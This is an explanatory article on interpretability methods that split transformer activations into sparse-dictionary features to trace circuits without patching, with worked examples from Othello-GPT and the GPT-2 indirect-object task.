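# Tracing circuits without patching: linear computation graphs from sparse dictionaries in Othello-GPT and GPT-2

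## Background: features, circuits and the trouble with patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, in enough detail for a person to follow the steps. Much of the work on language models consists of finding circuits, which are small parts of a network that together produce one behaviour, such as repeating a name. Before 2024, researchers found circuits mostly by patching. They overwrote an activation (one of the intermediate vectors a network computes), reran the model and measured what changed. In 2024, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai published two papers on tracing circuits without this step. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, February 2024) studies Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.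 *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, May 2024) studies GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Both papers rely on the fact that much of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is linear.

### The transformer as a sum

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual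 stream. At token $i$, after $L$ layers, it is

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(a_i^{\,l} + m_i^{\,l}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding (including the token's position), $a_i^{\,l}$ the attention output of layer $l$ and $m_i^{\,l}$ its MLP output. A last matrix turns the final sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

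Since the residual stream is a sum, one can split the input of any layer into the parts that came from each earlier layer and follow each part separately through the layer's input weights. Two layers can therefore be directly connected even if ten others lie between them.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs also add up. Each head does two separable jobs. Its OV circuit (for output and value) determines what information moves from an earlier token $j$ to token $i$:

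$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Its QK circuit (for query and key) determines the weights $A_{ij}$, that is, how much token $i$ attends to token $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The $W$ matrices are learned, and the softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For fixed weights $A$, the OV formula is linear in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record all its attention patterns, then run it again with the recorded patterns in place of freshly computed ones. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits are now a linear function of the input tokens. Freezing the patterns doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. The scores inside the softmax give part of the answer, because each score is linear in each of the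 two tokens' streams and so splits into contributions from pairs of terms. The attention weights don't split this way, because the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores in its row.

LayerNorm is one of two other components that make the computation nonlinear. Before each layer, it subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector and divides by the standard deviation. The division is nonlinear because the standard deviation depends on the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their analysis. A common practice, which He and colleagues follow, is to take the standard deviation from the actual run and treat it as a constant. This makes the operation linear without changing the output, but it gives no component credit for changing the scale.

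The MLP is harder to tame. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (each "neuron") and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\phi(W_{in}\,x)$$

A simple choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose a ReLU neuron responds only when its input exceeds 1.5, and two upstream terms each supply 1. Neither term would activate the neuron alone, but together they produce an output of 0.5, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide that 0.5 between them. MLPs hold more than half of a transformer's parameters, so a tracing method can't skip them. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs and called this a major weakness of their work.

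### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Each term in the sum above is the output of a whole layer, a vector of hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning. Interpreting a layer neuron by neuron mostly fails in language models, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

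The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in small ReLU networks on synthetic data, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, so features interfere with one another. But if each feature is active on only a few inputs, two interfering features are seldom active together, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

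How far real language models work this way is less certain than the toy models suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that neurons with mixed meanings do not by themselves prove superposition, and that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition. Finding such features is therefore only weak evidence for it. The features may still be better units than neurons, which is what matters for tracing circuits.

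The tool that extracts such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. In the notation of Ge and colleagues, it takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,f$$

The encoder $W_E$, with its bias $b_E$, produces a list $f$ of feature activations, longer than $x$ itself. The decoder $W_D$ rebuilds $x$ from them. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction, and $f_i$ is the strength with which feature $i$ is present. Training minimises

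$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total activation, which pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. As a rough guide to the outcome, He and colleagues cite an Anthropic dictionary of 2023 in which 10 to 20 features were typically active at once on a layer of 512 dimensions. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the part of $x$ that the dictionary misses is its error term.

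Now put a separate dictionary $S$ on everything that writes into the residual stream: the word embedding, each attention output and each MLP output. The stream at any token becomes

$$x = \sum_{S}\Big(\sum_i f_i^{S}\, d_i^{S} + \varepsilon^{S}\Big) + p$$

where $d_i^S$ is the direction of feature $i$ in dictionary $S$, $\varepsilon^S$ that dictionary's error and $p$ the embedding of the token's position. The terms are now mostly single features.

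The label L2A474 refers to feature 474 in the dictionary on the attention output of layer 2. An M in place of the A stands for the MLP, so L1M379 is feature 379 of the layer 1 MLP. Layers count from zero. Ge and colleagues put a dot before the number, as in L0M.88, and use an H for heads, so L1A.H1 is an attention head, not a feature. The number is only an index, so researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most to learn what it stands for.

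### Circuits and the "Mary and John" task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The paper studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

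They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference, the gap between the scores of the two names. A circuit like this identifies which heads pass information along, but researchers have to infer what that information is from extra experiments on each head. A graph with features as its nodes would also show what the information is.

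### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues built their circuit with patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the standard procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
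3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run.

If the answer shifts from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the component matters for the answer. The usual score is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. The experimenter repeats the third run for each component. Among the many variants, ablation overwrites the activation with zero or an average, while path patching confines the change to one route through the network, so that one can test whether head A matters *because of* its effect on head B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes most circuit discovery methods as built on activation patching. The method is appealing because it measures an effect in the real network, including its nonlinearities.

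Patching can disturb what it is meant to measure. An overwritten activation may put the network in a state that no ordinary text produces, where its response is a poor guide to how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda tested for this in the indirect object task by corrupting the prompt in two ways. They either swapped one name for the other or added heavy random noise to a name's embedding. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. Under noise, they split it almost evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that direct their attention recovered all of the lost logit difference after a swap (a fraction of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

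Zhang and Nanda raise the same concern about ablations, and recommend swapping in activations from another prompt because both prompts are then normal text. He et al. criticize patching in general for producing off-distribution activations, a broader claim than this experiment supports. Their criticism is fairer for single dictionary features, because the main replacement values they consider there, zero and the feature's average, are both ablations.

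Backup behaviour, in which other components compensate for one that is removed, can lead patching to understate that component's importance. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did something else took over the copying. They suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on factual prompts: what the layer adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. Replacing the output should lower the logit by at least the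 layer's direct contribution, since it may also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts the logit fell by less. A later attention layer increased its own contribution, and late MLPs that normally reduce the top answer's logit reduced it less. At middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they offset about 70% of the fall in the logit.

Analyzing an ordinary run avoids triggering the backups, but it does not eliminate all compensation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even without intervention. In those models, a feature's contribution to the residual stream may be gone one layer later, so an accurate trace has to include the cancelling terms. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, which is convenient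 for the 2024 work but also a reason to be careful when applying its results to newer models.

Patching also takes a lot of compute because it needs a forward pass for every candidate. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that $k$ components on $n$ examples take on the order of $nk$ passes. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, but much less so for features. Even in their small Othello model, He and colleagues counted about 1,000 active features in the residual stream of each token. Finding which of a thousand upstream features drive a single downstream one takes about a thousand passes, and doing the same for a thousand downstream features takes about a million.

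### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching removes most of that cost by estimating the effect of a patch instead of carrying it out. Let $L$ be the output of interest and $e$ an activation, with values $e_{clean}$ and $e_{corr}$ on the two prompts. To first order, putting the corrupted value into the clean run changes the output by

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{clean}}$$

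One backward pass yields the derivative for every activation at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover the whole model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used this method to rank the edges between components. On average over three tasks, it was better at recovering the circuits humans had already found than a slower method based on real patching. But its estimates were poor, correlating only weakly with the true patching effects on a task about completing Python documentation ($R^2 = 0.27$). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two ways the shortcut misses important components and proposed a correction for each. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes other variants that use integrated gradients, which average the derivative over several points between the two activations.

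All these repairs address the error in first-order estimates. Such an estimate is exact when the output depends linearly on the activation, but inaccurate when the function curves between the original and patched values, as it can in the softmax, LayerNorm and the MLPs. Freezing the attention patterns and the LayerNorm scale removes the first two nonlinearities but not those in the MLPs.

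## February 2024: a method for tracing features without patching

The framework of He and colleagues takes one quantity from an ordinary run of the model, such as a logit or a feature's activation, and splits it into contributions from features in earlier layers. The researcher then splits the activations of the largest contributors in the same way, and continues back towards the input tokens. For an attention layer, only the attention pattern and the LayerNorm scale have to be held fixed. For an MLP, a third quantity must also be held fixed, and the split is only approximate.

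### Where to train the dictionaries

Splitting a quantity into features requires the input of every layer to be a sum of features. Whether it is depends on which activations the dictionaries describe. Earlier work had mostly trained dictionaries on word embeddings, on the residual stream between layers, or on the hidden layer of the MLP (the neurons after the nonlinearity). Dictionaries trained only on word embeddings don't describe what the layers compute, and He and colleagues also reject the other two options.

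A dictionary trained on the residual stream is intuitively appealing because it describes everything the model has computed up to that depth. But activations at different depths have different distributions, so one shared dictionary fits them badly. Training a separate dictionary at each depth avoids this problem, but the features before and after a layer must then be matched before subtracting their activations can show what the layer added. For example, "tile c-3 is white" might be feature 12 before a layer and feature 840 after it.

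Part of the objection to the hidden layer is its size. In the team's Othello-GPT, the residual stream has 128 dimensions and each MLP has 512 neurons. A dictionary on the neurons has to handle vectors four times as long, and if its number of features grows in proportion, it has 16 times as many parameters. Much of that capacity could be wasted, because the matrix $W_{out}$ maps 512 numbers to 128. At least 384 of the 512 dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, and a feature that lies in them can't influence anything later in the model.

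They therefore train a dictionary on each output that goes into the residual stream, so that the features add up to the input of any later layer. Each dictionary belongs to one module, so each feature can also be traced to the module that produced it.

Dictionary errors also add up. When Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*) used dictionaries on module outputs in Anthropic's models, error accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the attributions. They therefore went back to residual-stream dictionaries, but this meant that attribution through the MLPs was no longer linear.

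Othello-GPT did not have this problem. Its dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but they were hardly sparse. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which discussed the paper a month after it appeared, noted averages of about 60 to 100 active features for activations of only 128 dimensions. Anthropic's researchers had found that features in such dictionaries tend to have several meanings when they are weakly active, and they wanted to see the analysis repeated with sparser dictionaries.

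About three quarters of the 1,024 features in each Othello dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated. He et al. suspected their choice of sparsity penalty. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* later reported that attention outputs occupy a subspace with an effective dimensionality of about 60% of the full space, and that this is a key cause of dead features. But the MLP dictionaries had as many dead features as the attention dictionaries, so the geometry of attention can't be the whole explanation.

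### Splitting an attention feature

Take feature $y$ in the dictionary on some attention layer's output. Let $e_y$ be its row in the encoder and $b_y$ its bias. The layer's output at token $i$ is a sum over heads $h$ and over the tokens $j$ up to and including $i$, so before the ReLU the feature's activation is

$$\tilde f_{y,i} = e_y^{\top}\sum_h\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,W_O^h W_V^h\,x_j + b_y$$

With the weights $A^h_{ij}$ frozen, this is linear in each $x_j$. Each $x_j$ is in turn a sum of upstream features $k$ with activations $f_{k,j}$ and directions $d_k$. Substituting that sum gives

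$$\tilde f_{y,i} \approx \sum_h\sum_{j\le i}\sum_k A^h_{ij}\; f_{k,j}\;\big(e_y^{\top}W_O^h W_V^h\,d_k\big) + b_y$$

where $k$ runs over the features of all the dictionaries on earlier modules. The approximation sign covers the dictionaries' errors and the position embedding, which one can keep as separate terms. With its scale frozen, LayerNorm is linear too, and the formula leaves it out.

Each term is a product of three numbers. Suppose a head attends from token $i$ to token $j$ with weight 0.8, an upstream feature at $j$ has activation 2, and the product of encoder, OV circuit and decoder in the brackets is 0.5. The upstream feature contributes $0.8 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If all the terms sum to 1, this one supplies 80% of the total. A share can exceed 100%, because other terms may be negative. The ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the total for an active feature equals its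 activation.

The bracketed number depends only on weights, so it is the same on every input. If it is zero, the upstream feature can't directly influence feature $y$ through that head. The terms can also be grouped and summed to show how much of an activation came through a given head, or from a given token or earlier layer. A logit can be split in the same way, using the token's row of the final matrix instead of the encoder row.

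With the LayerNorm scale frozen, a component's contribution correctly measures what it added in the actual run. But the contribution can poorly predict what would happen without the component, because removing the component rescales everything else in the stream.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap in GPT-2 Small. They computed each attention head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token twice, once with the LayerNorm scale kept from the run and once by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing LayerNorm. Over 1,000 sequences, the two results differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the recomputed effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

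A single dictionary feature is much smaller than the output of a whole head, but the relative error from freezing the LayerNorm scale need not be smaller, because a component's contribution and its influence on the scale shrink roughly in proportion. Freezing the scale also hides one form of the compensation that occurs under patching. Several components often support the same answer, and removing one of them shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm scales up the rest. Anthropic reported a finding by Rushing and Nanda that LayerNorm explains about 30% of this self-repair on the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest.

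### Why a head attends where it does

The attention weights in this calculation are given numbers. To find out where they came from, He and colleagues go back to the score that a head computes for a pair of tokens before the softmax. The score is bilinear (linear in each token's stream), so replacing both streams with their features gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j \approx \sum_p\sum_q f_{p,i}\;f_{q,j}\;\big(d_p^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_q\big)$$

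Each term now corresponds to a pair of features, $p$ at the token that attends and $q$ at the token it attends to. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed product is 0.1, the pair adds 0.6 to the score. With about 1,000 active features at each token, a single score has around a million pairs, but one can rank them to find the largest.

The decomposition explains why an attention score is high, but not why the head attends to one token more than another, because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores 3 and 1, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If some pair of features adds 2 to both scores, the weights stay the same, although that pair may now be the largest contributor to each score. If instead a third token with a score of 3 appears, the first token's weight drops to 0.47 while the explanation of its score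 doesn't change. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Kamath and colleagues used the same decomposition into pairs in 2025 and still had no automatic way to find the features at other positions that reduce a head's attention to them.

### Approximate Direct Contribution

An MLP feature raises the question left over from the neuron with a threshold of 1.5: how should one divide the output of a nonlinear function among inputs that produced it together? The rule that He and colleagues propose relies on the form of the common activation functions, which they write as

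$$\phi(z) = z\cdot\sigma(z)$$

The factor $\sigma(z)$ gates the neuron's input $z$. For the ReLU, the gate is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, the gate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so it rises gradually from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases.

Their rule, Approximate Direct Contribution, takes each neuron's gate from the actual run and treats it as a constant. What remains is linear. The credit that upstream feature $k$ receives for MLP feature $y$ is

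$$\mathrm{ADC}(k \to y) = e_y^{\top}\,W_{out}\Big[\big(W_{in}\,f_k d_k\big)\odot\sigma\big(W_{in}\,x\big)\Big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron. The first factor in the square brackets contains only feature $k$, while the gate contains the full input $x$. Anthropic described the procedure as multiplying through the MLP's weights "with a fixed gating mask".

By construction, the credits of all the inputs, including errors and biases, add up to exactly the MLP's output. Only the way the rule divides this total among the inputs is approximate. For the neuron with the threshold, the two upstream terms supply 1 each and the threshold acts as a bias of −1.5. The neuron is on, so its gate is 1 and the credits are 1, 1 and −1.5, which add up to the output of 0.5. Removing either term would turn the neuron off and lower the output by 0.5, so removal also gives the two terms equal weight,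 but half as much as the credits do.

For a ReLU neuron, the frozen gate equals the derivative, so the rule reduces to the product of gradient and activation. This isn't true of smoother functions. A GELU neuron with an input of −1 has a gate of 0.16 but a derivative of −0.08, because the GELU curve dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is still falling at −1. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while the gate is the share of the input that got through, which is a better guide to the effect of changing a sizeable part of it.

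Later work supports this choice. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, correct attribution patching by freezing attention weights, the LayerNorm scale and the activation gate, as the Fudan team did. But they take the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer. They compared their estimates with true patching effects on 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for plain gradients and 0.956 for the frozen version.

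That result is for all the frozen quantities together and for whole MLP outputs, so it doesn't show how well the gate rule divides credit among single features. But it is strong evidence that frozen gates give a better linear approximation of a transformer than its raw gradient does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses the technique to find circuits. In newer models, MLPs multiply two different projections of the input, so both papers add a rule that halves the gradient through that product to avoid counting it twice.

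The gates change from one input to the next, a weakness that better estimates don't remove. The same upstream feature, with the same activation, may receive a large credit in one game and none in another, depending on which neurons the rest of the input has switched on. Unlike the formula for attention, the formula for MLPs has no factor that stays the same for every input. Ge and colleagues gave this as their reason for replacing the MLP with a transcoder three months later.

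### The test against direct patching

He et al. checked the rule against what they call direct patching. This removes one upstream feature from the MLP's input, leaves the rest unchanged, reruns only that MLP and records how much the downstream feature changes. (Causal patching removes the feature where it arises and recomputes every module in between.) They didn't test attention this way, reasoning that the split there is linear and should in theory give identical results. That holds as long as the patched run also keeps the attention pattern and LayerNorm scale frozen.

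They sampled 10 games and took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers, 180 features in all. For each feature, they listed the five most important upstream features according to Approximate Direct Contribution and the five most important according to direct patching. They measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, and it averaged 0.68. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically disagreed about one feature in five.

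This is good agreement, given that each list draws on roughly a thousand candidates and two random lists would hardly ever overlap. But the test is narrow. It compares only which candidates appear on the lists, so it would miss errors in the size or order of the credits. Sizes can differ even when the ranking is right, as with the neuron with the threshold. The test also uses the most active features, which favours cases where upstream features switch neurons on, and the rule handles those cases best.

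He and colleagues expected the yardstick to change little whether a feature is replaced with zero or with its average, because the average of a sparse feature is close to zero. This is doubtful for their own dictionaries, in which three quarters of the 1,024 features are dead. Of the 256 or so that remain, 60 to 100 are active at a time, so a typical live feature is active on roughly a quarter to two fifths of all moves, and its average may not be small.

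### Suppressed neurons and OR gates

An upstream feature can raise the activation of an MLP feature by switching on neurons that promote the MLP feature or by switching off neurons that inhibit it. Approximate Direct Contribution captures the first effect, since the gate is never negative and the credit keeps the right sign, but it often misses the second.

Suppose a ReLU neuron lowers a downstream feature by the amount of its output. Without a certain upstream feature, the neuron's input would be 0.6. The upstream feature subtracts 1, so the input is −0.4 and the output is 0. Removing the upstream feature would raise the output to 0.6 and lower the downstream feature by 0.6. But the gate is 0 in the actual run, so the upstream feature gets no credit. If it had only reduced the neuron's output without bringing it to 0, the gate would have stayed open and the credit would have been correct.

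He and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might seem. Silencing inhibitors can only raise a feature to the level that the constant terms (the biases of the dictionaries and of LayerNorm) provide, so a strongly active feature usually needs something that pushes it up. They found that most MLP features split into interpretable contributions and that biases contributed little.

One exception they show is L4M319, a feature of the layer 4 MLP. Its main contributors turned out to be the decoder biases of the dictionaries on the layer 4 attention output and the layer 3 MLP output. These constants are the same for every game, so they can't explain why the feature was active in this one. The team's conjecture is that a neuron implements an OR gate, an example they take from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023):

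$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and $c$ is 0. When either input is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and $c$ is 1. When both are 1, the ReLU's input is −1 and its gate is 0, so all the credit goes to the constant 1 at the front of the formula and none to $a$ or $b$.

Patching also has trouble here. Setting $a$ to 0 while $b$ stays at 1 makes the ReLU's input 0, so $c$ is still 1, and the same happens if $a$ and $b$ are swapped. Each input looks irrelevant because the other is enough to keep $c$ at 1. He and colleagues conclude from this that neither their method nor patching can in theory identify both inputs of an OR gate.

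For patching, this is too strong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the result depends on the direction of the patch. Start from a corrupted run in which $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and restore one of them to its clean value. Now $c$ rises from 0 to 1, whichever input one restores, so patching finds both. The weakness of this direction is the AND gate, where restoring a single input achieves nothing. With $a = b = 1$ in the clean run, the approaches compare as follows:

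| | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | OR: $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Direct Contribution | credits 1 to each input and −1 to the constant | credits nothing to the inputs and 1 to the constant |
| Removing one input from the clean run | output falls from 1 to 0 | no effect |
| Restoring one input in a run where both are 0 | no effect | output rises from 0 to 1 |

Approximate Direct Contribution also misses effects that removal detects. Let $a$ be 1.5 and $b$ be 0, so that there is no redundancy and $a$ alone is responsible for the output. Removing $a$ lowers $c$ from 1 to 0, which reveals its effect. In the actual run, however, the ReLU's input is −0.5, so the gate is closed and the credit still goes to the constant. The rule fails when an input silences the neuron, whether or not a second input would have silenced it too.

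OR gates matter in practice because they describe backup behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that OR gates in language models typically join several backup paths for the same function. They also showed that methods that corrupt a clean run step by step recover only part of an OR gate, and that linear estimates of the same effect recover none of it, as in the Othello case. Their remedy is to search in both directions. A connection found only when they corrupt the clean run belongs to an AND gate, one found only when they restore the corrupted run belongs to an OR gate, and one found both times adds to the result. This remedy needs a second run for comparison, whereas the Fudan method is appealing because it needs only a single ordinary input.

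### The cost compared with patching

He and colleagues present their method as more efficient than patching, which they criticize for a cost that grows with the square of the number of features. Their own comparison is more modest. It gives the cost of finding how each of $n$ upstream features contributes to one downstream feature:

| Method | Cost | Activations outside the normal range |
|---|---|---|
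| Causal patching | $O(n)$ runs of the model | yes |
| Direct patching | $O(n)$ runs of one module | yes |
| He and colleagues | $O(n)$ runs of one module | no |

$O(n)$ means that the amount of computation grows in proportion to $n$. All three methods scale at the same rate, and all three become quadratic for $n$ downstream features. The new method takes less work than causal patching because it reruns one module rather than the whole model. Othello-GPT has 12 attention and MLP modules, so the saving is at most about twelvefold, regardless of the number of features. The table shows no saving over direct patching.

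In fact, the table overstates what the method has to cost. With the gates frozen, the credit is linear in the upstream feature, so one can rearrange the formula for Approximate Direct Contribution as

$$\mathrm{ADC}(k \to y) = f_k\,d_k^{\top} g, \qquad g = W_{in}^{\top}\big(\sigma(W_{in}x)\odot W_{out}^{\top}e_y\big)$$

The vector $g$ doesn't depend on $k$, so one backward pass computes it for the downstream feature, and each upstream feature then needs only a single dot product. Patching, by contrast, has to evaluate the nonlinear function again for each removal. Ge and colleagues built their later method around this kind of backward pass.

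The method's clearer advantage, shown in the last column of the table, is that it never feeds the model an altered activation. It is uncertain how much this matters for single features. Direct patching changes one module's input by one feature out of about a thousand, which disturbs the model far less than knocking out whole heads, and the paper doesn't measure how much harm patching a single feature does. He and colleagues disclaim any "overwhelming superiority" over patching dictionary features, and recommend their method as an efficient alternative to feature ablation.

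## What the method found in Othello-GPT

He and colleagues first applied their method to the board game Othello, where it is easy to check what a feature stands for. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

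Othello-GPT reads a game as a list of moves, with one token for each square played, and predicts the next legal move. Its input never includes the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced it, used Othello because there are far too many possible games to memorize, while the rules are much simpler than those of chess. The model was trained on games of random legal moves, so there is no strategy to learn. It is useful for testing interpretability methods mainly because a short program can replay the moves and give the true state of every square. He et al. also valued the small vocabulary of 60 tokens and the fact that no move occurs twice in a game, which makes concepts harder to confuse.

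The researchers trained their own version of Othello-GPT, with 6 layers instead of 8, a residual stream of 128 dimensions instead of 512, and 1.2 million parameters instead of about 25 million. They trained it without dropout to limit redundancy. It predicted legal moves 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. Each dictionary had 1,024 features, eight for every dimension of the activations.

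### The features and the earlier probes

To interpret a feature, they ran the model on 1.2 million board states, took the 2,048 that activated the feature most and looked for what these had in common, such as the last move, the legal moves or the pieces on each square. For L0A622, the last move was f-1 in all 2,048 cases, so they read the feature as "the current move is f-1". They describe four main kinds:

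| Kind of feature | Where they found it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current move | mostly layer 0, also the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 | L0M205: the move is c-1 and flips the piece to its upper right |
| Board state | from the layer 1 attention to the layer 4 MLP | L1M158: e-2 holds one of the player's own pieces |
| Empty square | layer 5 attention | L5A336: c-3 is empty |
| Legal move | layer 5 MLP | L5M733: b-3 is a legal move |

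The legal-move features contribute directly to the logits of their moves. Across the layers, the features follow roughly the expected order, from the last move to the board state to the legal moves.

The procedure describes only a feature's strongest activations. Features in these dictionaries are commonly active on a quarter of all moves. Such a feature has about 300,000 activations in the sample, so the top 2,048 are less than 1% of the total.

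Earlier researchers had looked for such features with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given property from a model's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes for the board state reached at most about 75% accuracy when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player at that move. Adding the probes' directions to the residual stream changed which moves the model predicted, so the model uses this information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) also reports a linear representation of the pieces that causally affects the model's decisions.

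Probes need labels, so they find only what the researcher thought to look for. In dictionaries trained without labels, He and colleagues report finding every type of feature that the probing studies had found. The dictionaries also show which module writes a feature, but not when the information first becomes available. In the original model, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention layer. The empty-square features in layer 5 may therefore repeat information that was in the residual stream much earlier.

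### Assembling the board around one tile

For their first circuit, He and colleagues ran the model on a randomly chosen game and took the most active feature in the layer 2 attention output, L2A474. It stands for the state of six tiles around one spot on the board after move 8, which white had just played. Splitting its activation through the OV circuits gave three top contributors, all from the layer 1 MLP but each at a different move:

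- At move 6, also white's, L1M179 indicates that one of the tiles is "mine". It is still white's at move 8, and head 5 carries this forward.
- At move 7, black's, L1M755 indicates that three tiles are "mine". They belong to the opponent from white's point of view, and head 2 carries them forward as such.
- At move 8 itself, L1M379 indicates that two tiles are "mine", one of which white has just flipped. Head 5 carries this information too.

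In each case, one head accounted for 105% to 113% of what the contributor supplied through the layer, and the other heads for almost nothing. From the attention patterns, the team inferred that head 5 attends to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's. Using separate heads makes sense, because "mine" must stay "mine" when it comes from the player's own earlier move but become "theirs" when it comes from the opponent's. A head applies the same OV matrix to every token it attends to, so it can't do both to the same feature.

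The circuit is simpler than the computation it represents, because the top three contributors supply only a small part of L2A474's activation. He et al. say that most of the rest comes from features with the same or nearly the same meaning, so the model is redundant even without dropout.

Copying old board states forward can also introduce errors, because a piece may have changed colour since. The team suggests that newer information usually compensates for outdated information, and that the model may make wrong decisions when this fails. They left this idea for future work, but it shows how a feature-level trace could explain a particular mistake.

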